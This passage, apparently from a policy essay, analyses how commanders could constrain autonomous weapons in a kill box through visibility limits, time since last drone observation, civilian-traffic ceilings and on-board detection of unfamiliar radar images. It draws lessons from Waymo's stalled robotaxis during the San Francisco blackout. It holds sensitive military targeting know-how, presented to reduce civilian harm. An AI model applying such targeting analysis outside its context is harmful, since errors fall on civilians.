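A second version could keep those limits and add:

- Hold fire while visibility is below 5 kilometres.
- Hold fire over any ground that no drone has observed in the past 20 minutes.
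- Hold fire if drone crews have counted more than ten civilian vehicles in the box in the past 20 minutes.
- Attack only in the marked fields, where pictures from this type of camera match those from the test range.
- Stop for the rest of the window if refugees enter the box or friendly troops approach it.

Test results can supply some of these numbers. If testers never flew the weapon in visibility below 5 kilometres, nobody knows its error rate in those conditions. The limit on civilian traffic follows from the expected number of false engagements, F = np, where n is the number of civilian vehicles the weapon encounters and p is the probability that it mistakes any one of them for a target. If the commander accepts F = 0.05 and the recognizer mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for tanks, n cannot exceed ten. If it mistakes 5% of them, n cannot exceed one.

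The 20-minute limit on the age of the last look also restricts the size of the box. A drone that covers 100 square kilometres an hour can pass over this box every 15 minutes, but covering a whole keypad of the kill box grid every 20 minutes would take eleven such drones.

At 13:40 a bank of fog cuts visibility to 1 kilometre. A lorry a kilometre away keeps 5% of its contrast, compared with 55% when visibility is at the 5-kilometre limit. Under the first order, the weapon may keep attacking until 15:00. Under the second, it has to hold fire until the fog clears, if it can measure visibility, for example from how much of a laser pulse the air scatters back. If it can't, the last-look rule serves as a backup. The drone's camera can't see the ground through the fog, so permission to attack lapses by 14:00, as long as the crew doesn't count a pass over fog as an observation.

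Now suppose the afternoon stays clear, but 30 vehicles full of refugees enter the box at 14:10. Under the first order, the weapon can keep attacking for another 50 minutes. If it encounters each vehicle once, the convoy adds 0.15 expected false engagements at the tested error rate. Mattresses and furniture on the roofs could raise the rate to 5% and the expected number to 1.5.

Under the second order, the drone passes over that road at 14:05, just before the convoy arrives. The crew finds the convoy on the next pass, at 14:20, and cancels the attack. If the enemy shot the drone down at 14:06, permission to fire along the road would lapse at 14:25, 20 minutes after its last pass. A convoy that nobody has seen can therefore be at risk for at most 20 minutes, however long the time window is.

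An attack can stay below the traffic ceiling and still be unlawful. Emily Defina, a Red Cross legal adviser, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that the law requires judgements about a particular situation, and that numbers and technical indicators cannot replace those judgements. A vehicle count records a bus with fifty passengers as one vehicle and misses people in cellars. Exceeding the ceiling can trigger a halt, but a commander still has to decide whether the attack should begin.

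### Detecting unfamiliar images on board

Designers can also equip a weapon with software that estimates whether an image resembles the ones its recognizer was trained on. If the software flags an image as too different, the weapon could end the engagement or ask an operator for input, the two responses in Directive 3000.09.

One method uses the recognizer's confidence. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, calculates

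S = maxᵢ e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/τ)

where zᵢ is the network's raw score for vehicle type i, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the scores separate. S is the share of the total that goes to the leading type. With seven types, it falls to one in seven when the network has no preference. If S is below a threshold, the software withholds its answer. Inkawhich also trained the network to be unsure about a large collection of other radar images, mostly of ships.

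In his test, the network learned seven of the ten MSTAR vehicles from 25 images each, and the other three served as unfamiliar vehicles. A randomly chosen image of a known vehicle scored higher than one of an unfamiliar vehicle 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Against random noise, which no one would mistake for a vehicle, the figure was 99.5%.

Known vehicles seen from a steeper angle also scored low, so a threshold strict enough to reject the unfamiliar vehicles would have rejected most of the known ones at that angle too. More training images might help, since the 84% figure was only 56% with one image per type.

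Another method measures how far a new image is from the training images. Just before a network produces its output, it reduces the image to a list of numbers, called features. The software compares this list with those of the training images and flags the new image if even the closest match is farther away than a set threshold. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tried this at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained networks on simulated radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles with heavy noise added, and set the threshold to flag about 1% of such images. The table gives results for the network that did best on real images during development.

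| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correct among those passed | Correct among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the noise | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Real, familiar angle | 32% | 92% | 78% |
| Real, steeper angle | 96% | 100% (only five images) | 80% |
| Photographs of household objects | 100% | – | – |
| Random noise | 100% | – | – |

On the 1,345 real images from familiar angles, the network made 172 mistakes. The check flagged 96 of them and missed 76. It also flagged 336 correct identifications. A weapon that held fire whenever the check flagged an image would have avoided just over half of its mistakes but lost more than a quarter of its correct identifications.

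The share of images flagged was also a poor guide to a network's accuracy. Another network in the study had 88% of its steep-angle images flagged and identified 26% of them correctly, while the one in the table had 96% flagged and identified 81% correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their check cannot replace measuring accuracy. Many tests of such detectors would not reveal this problem because, as *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out, they score a detector on whether it finds unfamiliar images, regardless of whether the recognizer gets those images wrong.

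### Familiar but wrong

A network trained to separate tanks from lorries has to learn only what distinguishes the two. If a low hull and a long barrel are enough to tell them apart, a combine harvester with its unloading pipe swung out may produce much the same features as a tank. The check then finds a close match between those features and those of the training images.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with photographs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, because it had never been trained to tell the two apart. A distance check ranked dogs as less familiar than the known classes only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

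Adding an "anything else" class helps only when the examples in it resemble what the system later encounters. In another of their experiments, a network trained with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. A weapon's designers would have to guess which vehicles, loads and decoys it will encounter.

Newer methods still let many unfamiliar images through. *TriScore* (2026) reports four tests on small images, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar ones. On average, its method also accepted 50% of images from unfamiliar classes, and a rival method accepted 48%. A check that rejected half of all unfamiliar vehicles would not necessarily halve false engagements. If the check relied on confidence, the vehicles it let through would tend to be those the recognizer had labeled as tanks with the highest confidence.

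Some poor results come from bad tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that listed a class the network had been trained on as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised the detection score from 0.326 to 0.911, where 1 is perfect. These detectors also have some theoretical support. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that detection can work, under certain assumptions, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, but cannot be perfect if they do. An enemy who builds a good decoy is trying to create that overlap.

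On-board detection is therefore most useful for large changes, such as a broken sensor or an image full of noise. It cannot replace the limits on traffic or the last look. A tank with children beside it is still a familiar object that the recognizer has identified correctly, so on-board detection would not flag it.

### Dark traffic lights inside the approved area

Companies and regulators also use maps to set where a driverless car's software may operate. Engineers call the conditions for which they designed a driving system its operational design domain, which can include weather, lighting and types of road as well as places. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, labelled a map of its Northern California service area "Operational Design Domain Map" in a document held by the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC. That label makes it easy to mistake the boundary on the map for the whole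 domain.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described driverless cars stopping in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, although they were inside their approved area.

Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic lights. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited at junctions for an answer. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed,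 and called the event an "operational management failure".

The number of stranded cars is often overstated. The county transport authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The Voice of San Francisco, which covered the same March 2026 city hearing, reports 1,593 stoppages but only about 800 cars in the blackout zone, so some cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. City staff waited up to 53 minutes on Waymo's emergency hotline, and SFCTA says the stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

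The cars could handle a single dark traffic light, but when hundreds of them met dark lights on the same evening, their requests overwhelmed the people assisting them. The same could happen to someone supervising weapons. Suppose one operator supervises ten weapons, each weapon asks for help once an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer. The operator has ten minutes of work per hour. If fog then makes each weapon ask every five minutes, the requests create two hours of work every hour, and the queue grows by 60 requests an hour.

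Waymo responded by reducing the number of requests. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports its product director as saying that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so cars can cross dark junctions without asking. This is reasonable for a manoeuvre the cars have made thousands of times. But if fog overwhelmed the operators of autonomous weapons, dropping the human check would remove it just when the conditions had changed.

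Waymo also restricts its cars by weather. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that it paused service there after a flash flood warning. But on 20 April 2026, one of its cars detected a flooded road that might be impassable, and its software slowed the car without stopping it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles as a result (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). An order for a weapon likewise has to specify what the weapon should do in response to each measurement.

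After that incident, Waymo excluded more times and places with a high risk of flooding. A month later, another car entered a flooded road in Atlanta. Tolomia (2026), in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*, reports that the road had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any warning. Waymo's monitoring relied partly on those official alerts, according to The Next Web. An event that cancels permission can therefore also be a proxy for the condition that matters. If an order ends permission when forecasters issue a fog warning, the weapon may keep firing in fog that arrives without one.

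### What the conditions cost

Someone has to watch for most of these conditions, and critics doubt that armies have enough people. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions, which find armoured vehicles within seconds, so supervising each one would take 40 operators. This example is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but one drone crew could check the ground for all 40 munitions before the release. Work himself wants anyone who authorizes an attack to know enough about the surroundings, including whether civilians are there.

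The enemy can also jam the radio link. If a cancellation message never arrives, the weapon remains free to fire, so it is safer for permission to lapse unless someone renews it. In the invented order, a two-hour attack with a 20-minute limit needs five renewals. If each independently has a 90% chance of getting through, the weapon keeps its permission for the whole attack 59% of the time. Under this design, jamming protects the enemy's tanks as well as any civilians. A commander may accept that near a town, but not for a gun defending a ship against missiles.

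The United States developed a weapon called LOCAAS to find missile launchers in a kill box of about 160 square kilometres. According to CNAS, the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared unintended engagements, especially if the search area or the mission grew. A data link could have let operators intervene, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

Staffs facing an unplanned target may have only minutes to write an order, but they can prepare limits on visibility and traffic in advance from the test report. Checking the terrain against the terrain used in testing takes longer, because staffs need suitable pictures of the ground. If there are none, the terrain condition is unmet, and the commander at least knows that the test results may not apply.

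Strict conditions may also leave the weapon unused. If five independent conditions each hold 80% of the time, all five hold together only 33% of the time. In practice they would probably coincide more often, because clear weather helps with both visibility and the last look. Work warns that requiring live supervision of every weapon could push commanders towards unguided ones that kill more civilians. Strict conditions could also lead to more harm if commanders shell the village instead, which could be much worse, but waiting an hour for the fog to lift may do little harm.

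### The case for a small box and a short window

A weapon can enforce an area and a time limit without a drone overhead or a message from an operator, and investigators can check afterwards whether it stayed within those limits. Each extra condition adds a number that someone can set wrongly or measure badly. A long list of conditions can also create false confidence. For example, the invented order has five extra conditions, and none of them would exclude a decoy.

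Shortening the window can prevent as many false engagements as a lot of monitoring. On the desert road described earlier, cutting the window from two hours to ten minutes reduced the expected number of false engagements from 0.65 to 0.1. If the window stayed at two hours and observers kept the weapon away from 80% of passing vehicles, the expected number would be 0.13.

The length of the time window matters little in some places. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that listened for submarines and released a torpedo at hostile ones. CNAS rates its risk of unintended engagements as extremely low. The mine did not target surface ships, there was nothing civilian underwater, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

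Few places on land are like that. A ten-minute window would not have protected the 180 vehicles parked in the village, and a small box can be full of fog when the weapon arrives. A commander would do best to start with the smallest area and shortest window that suit the mission, then add conditions only for large remaining risks that someone can observe. The first condition to add is probably a limit on the time since the area was last observed. Renewing permission takes another look by a drone, but the weapon can enforce the limit with its own clock, so permission expires even if jamming has cut every link.
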